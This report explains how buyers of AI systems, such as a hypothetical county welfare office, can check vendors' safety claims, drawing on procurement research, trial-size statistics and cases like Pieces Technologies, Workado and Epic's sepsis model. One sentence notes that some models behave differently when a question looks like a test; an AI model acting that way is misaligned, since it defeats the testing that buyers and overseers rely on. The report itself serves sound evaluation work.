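# Independent technical advice for buyers of AI systems, and how vendors' safety claims are checked

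## Why buyers of AI systems depend on what sellers tell them

The great majority of firms and public bodies get artificial intelligence (AI) by buying it under contract, and few have a data science team that could build it, according to techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline*, a 2026 report from the trade association of the British technology industry. The buyer is the organisation that pays for an AI system and answers for its use, and the vendor is the company that sells it the finished product. Before the buyer signs, the vendor will usually make a safety claim, which is a statement that the product is safe in some respect, such as that it will not give out private data or will seldom invent an answer. Many buyers cannot check for themselves whether these claims are true.

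### Who knows what along the supply chain

Few vendors make the whole product themselves. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of organisations in which "upstream" companies supply what "downstream" ones need for their AI work. Chip makers and the cloud companies that rent out computing power are far upstream. Developers use that computing power to train large general-purpose models, other companies build applications on the models, and organisations and members of the public use the applications. Cen and colleagues collected links between about 9,700 actors from more than 13,000 public documents. Their map has gaps because companies do not publish their private deals, so a buyer cannot count on the public record to trace everything a product depends on.

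Suppose a county welfare office wants an assistant on its website to answer residents' questions about benefits, such as who qualifies for food assistance, which documents to bring and when a payment will arrive. The office receives about 3,000 such questions a month. A small vendor that trains no models itself offers a product. It pays for access to a large developer's model and adds written instructions, a store of benefit rules and a filter meant to stop improper answers. A third firm, the integrator, connects the product to the county's website and case records. The office employs a procurement officer, a lawyer and many caseworkers who know the benefit rules by heart, but nobody who has tested an AI model.

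| Link in the chain | What it knows | What it usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model, how the model did in its tests, some of the ways it fails | That a welfare office uses the model, and for what |
| Vendor | Its own instructions, rule store and filter, and any tests it ran on them | How the model works inside, and which faults the developer has found but not published |
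| Integrator | Which county records the assistant can reach | How the model and the filter behave once they can reach them |
| Buyer | The rules, the residents, and what a wrong answer costs them | Most of what the other three know |

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, put the general point in similar terms: developers know the limits of their models but not the uses, buyers know their own use best but may never hear of faults that someone found further up, and nobody has the complete picture. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Reed and colleagues call the company in the middle the "deployer", while the EU's AI Act uses that word for the organisation that puts the system to use.)

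According to Reed and colleagues, companies may not pass knowledge of a risk down the chain because of commercial secrecy or because they do not realise they have created the risk. They add that some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so no single company creates them. In the county's case, the developer tests the model without the vendor's filter, the vendor tests the filter without real case records, and the integrator then connects both to the case records. A resident's question could make the system reveal a neighbour's file even though every part had passed its own test. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes the same division of control, and adds that companies building on a rented model may be unable to see its inner workings. A vendor can therefore make a false safety claim in good faith, and asking it harder questions will not always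 help. Microsoft, which has a stake in how the law divides responsibility along the chain, funded the work of Reed and colleagues, but their account of who knows what does not depend on their legal proposals.

### The market for lemons

When one side of a deal knows more about the goods than the other, economists call it an information asymmetry. The classic account, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), uses the example of second-hand cars. A car's owner has driven it and knows whether it is good or a "lemon" (a bad car). Buyers cannot tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. Most of the cars left on sale are then lemons, buyers come to expect lemons, and the price falls further.

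Akerlof used a small model to show that trade can stop entirely when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose that the values of cars to their present owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and that every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Everyone would gain if all the cars changed hands. At a price of $1,000, however, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The cars on offer are then worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, who will not pay $1,000. At any other price *p*, the average car on offer is likewise worth *p*/2 to its owner and only three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so no car is sold.

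The AI market has not collapsed in this way, and real buyers, unlike those in the model, can rely on references and trials. The concern is a milder effect. Suppose three vendors bid for the county's contract and only one has spent heavily on testing. That vendor charges more, but all three promise a safe and accurate assistant, so the county chooses the cheapest. The careful vendor then has little reason to test as much next time. Akerlof counted this kind of harm among the costs of dishonesty, which include honest businesses closing or never opening as well as customers being cheated.

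Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested a market of this kind on 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and could either decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time on average and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad. People who saw only the systems' names chose bad ones roughly in proportion to how many there were. They learned after every decision whether it had been right, but their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved.

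Other groups saw an accuracy score for each system. A third of the bad systems also had a high score, much as a real product can do well on a published test and badly on the buyer's own cases. The scores still clearly raised people's earnings when three or six systems in ten were bad. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, probably because someone who avoided every low score still had four systems to choose from, three of them bad. Choosing was harder than in real purchasing in one way, because the pool changed every round and nobody could learn to trust a particular system. It was easier in another, because participants found out within seconds whether each answer was right, and a welfare office does not.

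### Qualities that stay hidden after the sale

Akerlof named several institutions that protect buyers, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A guarantee pays out when the product fails, and a brand loses sales when disappointed customers stay away. Both depend on the customer noticing that something is wrong. Someone who buys a bad used car will usually notice within a few months of driving it. Economists call a used car an experience good because customers learn its quality by using it, unlike a search good such as a coat, which they can judge in the shop.

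Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the standard example. The owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part or whether the mechanic fitted one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, say the difficulty arises because customers don't know what they need. They cite a Swiss study which suggests that this ignorance harms customers. In that study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

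An AI system has qualities of both sorts. The county will soon notice if its assistant is slow, refuses ordinary questions, or misstates an income limit that every caseworker knows. Other faults can last for years without anyone in the office noticing. If the assistant wrongly tells a resident that she does not qualify, she will probably not apply, and the office will never hear from her. If the assistant gives worse advice in Spanish than in English, each answer may look reasonable, and the difference appears only when someone compares many of them. A year without a successful attack on the filter may mean that the filter is strong or that nobody has tried to attack it.

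Buyers can easily miss rare harms because they may use a system for a long time before one occurs. Suppose the assistant reveals another resident's data in one answer out of 100,000. At 3,000 questions a month, it gives 36,000 answers a year, and the chance of no leak in the first year is about 70%. A county's first year will therefore most likely look the same whether or not its assistant has this flaw. Safety claims tend to concern rare harms like this, since they are promises that something will never, or hardly ever, happen.

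How much customers can judge for themselves depends on their expertise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with medical training may be able to judge whether a proposed treatment is necessary, and for that patient the problem may disappear. The county could similarly record the assistant's answers and have caseworkers check a sample each month, which would reveal many of the wrong refusals. But knowing the benefit rules would not enable them to judge how hard the filter is to defeat.

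### How well buyers can judge what they buy

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published evidence on the skill of actual buyers in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). Its auditors studied 13 purchases in depth: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs, and two at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. They analysed 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025, and interviewed officials at these four agencies and the Department of Commerce. GAO picked the 13 purchases for variety, so the results do not generalise to all federal buying.

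Officials at all five agencies reported that limited access to technical experts, such as data scientists and software engineers, made AI hard to buy. Their agreement carries less weight than the individual cases, because GAO started from difficulties that most of the agencies had raised and then confirmed that all five shared them. At Veterans Affairs, officials were buying Automated Decision Support, a system that helps to assess veterans' benefit claims. They struggled to set effective evaluation factors, the criteria by which an agency scores competing bids, because they lacked technical expertise. This problem affects the rest of the purchase, since a buyer who does not know what to score can hardly tell which of the vendors' claims need checking.

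A shortage of experts was not the only problem. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

Buyers tend to lose what they learn about AI systems, while a vendor can learn from every sale. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record of the problem, so colleagues who use the same contract elsewhere may have to discover it again. None of the four agencies that GAO studied in depth collected such lessons systematically, and officials at all five said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

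GAO included Defense and Homeland Security because their AI purchasing was relatively mature. A county office is probably in a weaker position. The closest evidence comes from England, where the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Spending wisely* (2024) found that local governments buying AI lacked coherent support and guidance.

British regulators had found the same weakness earlier. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of UK regulators, held two workshops with 23 vendors and buyers in the autumn of 2022. DRCF's *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems*, published in March 2023, concluded that buyers can lack the expertise to scrutinise what they are buying, and that vendors may limit what they share. Some procurement teams had asked vendors, "Does this solution contain an algorithm?" Vendors complained that competitors won contracts by quoting only their most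 flattering figures. A vendor could get such figures by testing an age-checking system on photographs taken in ideal conditions. Complaints about competitors deserve some caution, but these describe the pressure that Akerlof's model predicts. Some vendors also had a reason to withhold information, because they feared that a buyer who learned too much could rebuild the product.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, pointed out in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* that a buyer with so little understanding may not even be able to tell which information it has not received. He also warned that the sample was small.

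The techUK report suggests that little had changed by March 2026, when the association held a half-day workshop with vendors, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers. The workshop found that buyers rarely request model cards, in which developers describe what a model is for, how it did in tests and where it should not be used. This is largely because most procurement staff do not know how to interpret them. The workshop also found that most vendors disclose too little, and that buyers lack the leverage or the knowledge to demand more. A half-day discussion is weak evidence, but techUK is an association of technology companies and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little vendors disclose.

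Sometimes nothing prompts the buyer to ask the vendor about AI. According to techUK, vendors regularly switch on AI features in products that customers already have under contract, sometimes without the customers' knowledge. GAO found a milder case at the General Services Administration, which acquired software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot the agency had not required.

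According to a 2024 essay from the Open Contracting Partnership, public buyers cannot realistically develop the necessary safeguards by themselves, because they lack the technical capability and the position of a regulator, and trying would expose them to capture by the industry. A buyer like the county has three options. It can make its own checks by sending the vendor a questionnaire, reading the documents the vendor returns and trying the assistant on real cases. It can also engage an independent adviser, a technical expert who works for the buyer and gains nothing from which product it chooses. Medicine has long used a similar separation. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that keeping doctors and pharmacies separate means that whoever prescribes a drug does not profit from selling it. US federal agencies can turn to federally funded research and development centers, which are not allowed to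 compete with industry. Finally, the county can look for an outside audit, in which an examiner with access to non-public information about the company and its product reaches a stated conclusion. Several vendors and buyers at the DRCF workshops wanted independent audits, though the regulators left open who would pay for them.

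## What a safety claim says, and what evidence would support it

A safety claim has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. Suppose a bidder for the county's contract promises "a safe and accurate assistant". No test result can contradict that, because the bidder has not said what "safe" means. The county could test a claim like "With its filter on and with access to the case records, release 4.2 of the assistant reveals one resident's data to another in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers to questions that residents type on the county's website in English or Spanish. A testing firm that the county chose measured this in March on 40,000 questions from last year's enquiries."

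### The parts of a testable claim

A complete safety claim includes the system's name and version, the conditions of use, the type of harm counted, the rate of that harm, who measured it, and the data they used. If any of these is missing, the vendor can keep making the claim after the facts have changed.

The version matters because AI products change after the sale. The vendor may rewrite the product's instructions or adjust its filter, and the developer may replace the underlying model without the vendor changing anything. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") models. They warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to come with its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. A buyer can treat a vendor's test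 result the same way. A result for release 4.1 is a reason to expect something similar from release 4.2, but nobody has measured release 4.2 itself.

Conditions of use include who asks the questions and in which languages, which records the system can reach, and which safeguards are on. If the vendor measured a leak rate before the integrator connected the case records, that rate is of little use to the county, because the assistant had no access to anyone's file during the test.

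The harm needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. For example, the definition should settle whether it is a leak if the assistant confirms that a neighbour receives benefits but gives no amount. It also has to specify the unit of counting, because a vendor will naturally prefer the unit that gives the smaller figure. If one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error and a typical conversation runs to ten answers, it is also correct to say that about one conversation in 100 contains a serious error.

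To assess the measurement itself, the county would want to know who picked the test questions, who judged the answers, and whether anyone left out results. The vendors who complained to British regulators about competitors' flattering figures were objecting to the measurement, though the competitors may well have reported their numbers correctly.

### Kinds of claim

The parts above best fit a claim about an error rate. Vendors also make claims about refusals, attacks, data, their own working methods and the law, and these need other evidence.

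| Kind of claim | Example | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | "Fewer than 1 in 200 answers misstate a benefit rule" | Caseworkers mark a large random sample of real answers | Clearly more errors in such a sample than the rate allows |
| Refusal of harmful requests | "It will not help anyone forge a pay slip" | Testers send many such requests in varied wording, mixed with legitimate questions that look similar | Help with a forgery |
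| Resistance to attack | "Outsiders cannot get round the filter" | Skilled attackers fail, with a stated amount of time, tools and access | One attack that works under those conditions |
| Data protection | "Nobody keeps residents' questions or trains a model on them" | An outsider inspects storage settings, deletion logs and the contracts along the supply chain | A stored copy, or a contract that lets the developer keep one |
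| Company process | "We test every release before it goes out" | Dated test records for each release, and staff whose accounts match them | A release without a record |
| Legal compliance | "The product complies with privacy law" | A list of the duties in a named law, with facts to show that the company meets each | One duty that it does not meet |

Refusal tests need to include legitimate questions as well as harmful ones, because an assistant that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. For example, a resident who asks what a valid pay slip looks like should get an answer.

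Claims about attacks differ from claims about error rates because attackers do not choose their questions at random. A filter might stop all but one wording in a million, but once somebody posts that wording online, it will work for everyone who copies it. A percentage of blocked attacks therefore means little without a description of the attackers. "Four specialists with full access to the product's settings tried for two weeks and could not get past the filter" is more useful to a buyer than "blocks 99.9% of attacks".

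Claims about data protection and company process mostly concern things that never appear in the assistant's answers. The county could read every answer for a year without learning whether the developer keeps copies of the questions. Evidence that a vendor follows a process also doesn't show that the process is adequate, since the vendor may test every release with a poor test.

### Verification, certification, compliance and fitness for purpose

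When the county asks a bidder for proof of a safety claim, the bidder may send a certificate or a statement that its product complies with the law. Either can be genuine and still leave the claim unverified. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the person making it does not control. Certification means that an outside body attests that a product, or a company's way of working, meets a published standard. A certificate for information security management, for example, is no evidence about whether the assistant states income limits correctly. Compliance means meeting the requirements of a law, regulation or contract. A law might require the county to tell residents that they are talking to a machine, without limiting how often the machine may be wrong.

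Brundage and colleagues make a similar division when they define an audit as both verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit that only verified claims could pass a company that made weak claims and met them. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. They judge that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. "Independently audited" can mean anything from a review of the company's own documents to a deep inspection, so a buyer needs to ask what the auditors examined.

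Even if all of this goes well, the system may not suit the buyer. An auditor could confirm a vendor's claim that the assistant answers 99% of questions about federal food assistance correctly, while most of the county's residents ask about a local housing scheme. Whether a system suits its purpose depends on the buyer's own cases and staff. Aival, whose software tests medical-imaging AI on a hospital's own scans before purchase, explains in *Aival Evaluate, Aival Analysis Lab* that AI products do not necessarily generalise to new situations. Aival profits if hospitals believe this, but the history of Epic's sepsis model, described below, supports this. Aival also reports that vendors are open to such tests when the customer requests them.

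### How many trials a claim needs

For a claim about a rate, the number of trials sets a limit on what anyone can conclude. Suppose the assistant fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system with a high failure rate would rarely get through many trials cleanly, so a clean run is evidence that *p* is low. How low? The usual convention is to find the *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and to call this the 95% upper bound:

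(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 (a month of the county's questions) | 0.1% |
| 36,000 (a year of them) | about 1 in 12,000 |
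| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A vendor that has checked 500 outputs and found nothing wrong can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below 0.6%. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, it would need to check about 300,000 outputs without finding a failure, and the county would take more than eight years to produce that many. Small tests also miss faults that are fairly common. If a fault occurs 1% of the time, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 trials will miss it.

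These figures assume that the test finds no failures. With one failure in *n* trials, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the vendor would need about 470,000 trials to support the same claim. A system also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. If a system failed on average once in 300,000 answers, 63% of tests of that size would still contain at least one failure.

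Refuting such a claim takes far less work than supporting it. If the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding at least one failure in 1,000 outputs is below 1%. A county that finds one leak in 1,000 answers therefore has good reason to disbelieve the vendor, but finding none would hardly support the claim.

Someone also has to judge each output, which can take longer than producing it. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes research by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Mendel, an AI company, in which a well-trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written medical summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working full time for a year.

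The trials must also be independent. A tester who puts 50 questions to the assistant ten times each has 500 outputs, but if the assistant answers each question much the same way every time, the test provides little more evidence than 50 trials. The upper bound is then about 6% instead of 0.6%.

### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, advertised a rate of this size. Its software summarizes hospital patients' condition and treatment for doctors and nurses. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, the company put its rate of "critical" hallucinations (false or misleading output from an AI model) below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000. The two figures are equal, so a hospital could not have learned from them how a critical hallucination differed from a severe one.

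At least four large Texas hospitals used the product and gave it patient data in real time. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports the allegation that the rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

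Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said did not mention the safety of its products. Pieces paid no penalty. It signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, which the Texas Business and Commerce Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, does not treat as an admission of a violation. The settlement therefore does not establish whether the advertised rate was true.

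*Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists the settlement's terms. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its products' output, it must explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it, details that were missing from the rate it had advertised. It may skip this explanation if it hires an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about the known limits of its products and about misuses that could make errors more likely.

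A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company looked for errors by having a second AI compare randomly selected summaries with the medical records and flag any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed and corrected the flagged summaries. This is a sensible way to avoid having clinicians read everything. Pieces had produced 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, enough to draw a sample of 300,000.

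The weak point is the second AI, because the physicians see only what it flags. If it catches half of the severe hallucinations, the measured rate is half the true rate, and 300,000 screened summaries without a confirmed error support only the claim that the true rate is below 1 in 50,000. Measuring the share it catches requires reading summaries it did not flag, or planting known errors and counting how many it finds. A hospital would also need to know whether the advertised rate counted errors before or after the physicians corrected them.

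Pieces pointed out that the industry had no standard way to grade hallucinations in clinical summaries. Researchers have since proposed some. For example, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes a scheme for classifying errors. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in 2025 and built Pieces' note-taking technology into a new product, according to Dallas Innovates (*Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*).

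### When the trials do not resemble real use

The rule of three holds only for inputs like those in the test. Suppose one in ten of the county's questions is in Spanish, and the assistant gets eligibility wrong in 5% of the Spanish questions and none of the English ones. Residents would receive about 15 wrong answers a month, an overall error rate of 0.5%. A vendor that tested 300,000 questions in English would find no errors and could report a rate below 1 in 100,000. The true rate would be 500 times as high, and testing another million English questions would not reveal the errors.

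Test questions can differ from real ones in less obvious ways too. Staff who invent questions tend to write full sentences and ask one thing at a time, while residents misspell words, leave out their household size and ask about three benefits at once. Some models also behave differently when a question looks like a test.

One such mismatch led to a case at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado had told customers that the tool's makers had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. But according to the FTC's *ContentatScaleAI Complaint*, Workado had not built, trained or tuned the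 underlying model, which was publicly downloadable. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that quotes the complaint, adds that the model had been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Student essays and blog posts were therefore unlike the text it was trained on.

The FTC approved the final order in August 2025. Workado may not advertise how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports for four years. The order did not require a payment, but later violations could cost up to $53,088 each. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), another law firm's note, says that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its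 model.

The agency has kept bringing such cases. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about those capabilities. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. They had sold small businesses an advertising service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations through people's phones and other devices. According to Mondaq's *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks Of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims*, the FTC alleged that the service consisted of buying lists of email addresses and reselling them at a markup.

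The FTC had also settled earlier cases with IntelliVision, which had described its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias, and with Evolv, over claims about an AI security screening system. These orders deter some false advertising, but they come after customers have bought the product. The county cannot assume that a regulator has checked a claim just because the vendor is still making it.

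### Epic's sepsis model

A claim can also mislead when the vendor has calculated its figures correctly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. Epic supplied a model that estimates every patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic's information sheet gave its accuracy as 76% to 83%.

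This figure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a perfect model would achieve 100%.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records, covering more than 27,000 adult patients and close to 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that they measured an AUC of 63%. The model raised no alert in 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or two thirds. It raised alerts for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. Jercich reported at the time, in *Research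 suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the study.

Most of the gap arose because the two sides counted different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and discarded scores from after a clinician had stepped in, when an alert has little value. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's existing suspicion could raise a patient's score. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition of onset and timing. Someone checking Epic's arithmetic would have passed it, although the figure was the wrong measure for a hospital that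 wanted early warning.

Later studies of the first version found the same weakness but differed on its size. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes research in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. A hospital that relied on another hospital's result could therefore have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the model would work for its own patients.

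Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals can tune this version on their own patients' records, and Epic trained it using a standard clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic had reported an AUC of 83% to 86% for the new version, and the four systems measured 82% to 92%, so the vendor's claim held up this time. The new version also did better than the old one at every site.

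Even so, no single alert threshold would have suited all four sites. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, that threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many cases or set off far too many alerts. At the thresholds the researchers set, between 74% and 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis.

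Wong and colleagues also calculated the AUC without patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. All four sites had tuned the model beforehand, so the results do not show how it performs straight from the vendor. Doctors were already receiving the model's alerts during the study and may have ordered tests and antibiotics because of them. The study's definition of sepsis relied partly on such orders, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was.

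In August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, and the better figures do not apply to it.

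## What a buyer without technical staff can check

The county welfare office can learn a good deal about the assistant before it signs, even though it cannot inspect the model. The easiest way is to send the vendor written questions, which takes an afternoon. The office can also ask for certificates, try the assistant on its own cases, and negotiate contract terms that hold the vendor to its promises. Those terms require a lawyer's time at the start and someone to keep track of them for as long as the contract runs.

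### Written questions

Buyers can use the AI FactSheet, a questionnaire published by the GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments formed in 2023 to share practical tools for governing AI. Its 23 open-ended questions include what the system is for, what data the vendor trained it on, how the vendor measures its performance and how well it currently performs. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the questionnaire. The coalition puts completed sheets in a public registry, where buyers can search for products.

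For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues collected 39 completed sheets for systems sold to US local governments. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials for 60 to 90 minutes each. Three of the four researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University. Two of the researchers scored the sheets separately, then settled their disagreements. They used a scale of 1 (minimal disclosure), 2 (partial) and 3 (substantive) from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group.

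Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score for this. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score and 10 got the middle one. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

Answers about performance were even worse. More than half of the sheets gave no results (21 by one count in the paper, 22 by another). Of the 21, 18 named a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. No sheet got the top score, which required the vendor to explain its method, results and plans for retesting, and to say who ran the tests. None of the reported tests used public data, so a buyer could not repeat a test or compare two products on the same questions.

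Even the sheets with figures were hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Another admitted that its chatbot for office staff scored 79.5% for precision, below its own target of 90%. The second vendor may have set itself a harder test, but a buyer who compared the two numbers would probably prefer the first product without good reason.

A vendor can therefore complete the whole sheet with relevant, well-written text and disclose almost nothing about safety. The coalition reviews sheets mainly for completeness, not accuracy. Many vendors treat the registry as advertising, and one told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also have legitimate reasons to disclose little, so a thin answer is poor evidence that a product is bad. Competitors can use public-records laws to obtain what a vendor tells a government,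 and a vendor that rents its model often does not know what the developer trained it on.

The exact counts depend on the researchers' judgement, because the scale was not made for a form with so many questions. But the gap between the answers on intended use and those on performance is too wide for differences in judgement to explain. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, since every vendor in it had joined a voluntary disclosure scheme.

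Kuehnert and colleagues argue that governments should keep using the sheets, because a completed sheet helps to open a dialogue that can produce better information. One official described a vendor that gave frank but imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. A vague answer can also suggest the next question. If a vendor writes that people review the system's output for bias, the buyer can ask who they are, how much they read and what they do when they find something. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and local governments to add pilots, system tests or independent audits. Their defence of the sheets is reasonable, but such a dialogue requires the buyer to have someone who knows which answers to doubt.

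The county can reduce its need for technical advice by asking vendors for test results and examples instead of descriptions. Instead of "Describe your approach to accuracy," it could write, "Send us the results of your last test of release 4.2, with the date, the number of questions, the number of wrong answers and ten of the wrong answers in full." A procurement officer can check whether the results arrived, and any caseworker can read ten wrong answers about benefits and judge how bad they are. A vendor that has no wrong answers to send has probably not tested much. The county can also ask which developer's model the product uses, when the developer plans to retire that model, and which former customer the county can call, though the vendor still selects everything it sends.

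### Certificates

Certificates are useful because someone other than the vendor has examined something. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often use them as a rough sign of good practice. AI buyers are likely to encounter two in particular, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001.

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's internal controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy. A control is a routine that prevents or catches a problem, such as cancelling an employee's passwords on the day they leave. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, which makes it much more useful to a buyer.

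A good Type 2 report would give the county some reason to believe that the vendor's former employees cannot read residents' questions. It would not cover the leak the county fears most, in which the assistant reveals a neighbour's file to someone who words a question cleverly. That can happen even when every password and server is in order.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. An outside body checks that the organisation has these and follows them before issuing a certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation works, and the standard sets no maximum error rate for any product. A vendor could record the risk that its assistant will wrongly turn people away, judge that risk acceptable, and keep its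 certificate. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check each year, and the vendor may release dozens of versions in that time.

The county most wants to know how a model behaves, whether it is biased, and whether it suits a particular setting. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, no comparable certificates exist for any of these.

A buyer needs no technical training to ask the questions that Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends about a SOC 2 report: which systems it covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. The question about coverage matters most when a small vendor's product runs on another developer's model, because the report may cover the vendor's own systems and exclude the developer's, even though every resident's question passes through them. The county should ask for the full report, because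 a badge on a website does not show exclusions or the controls that failed.

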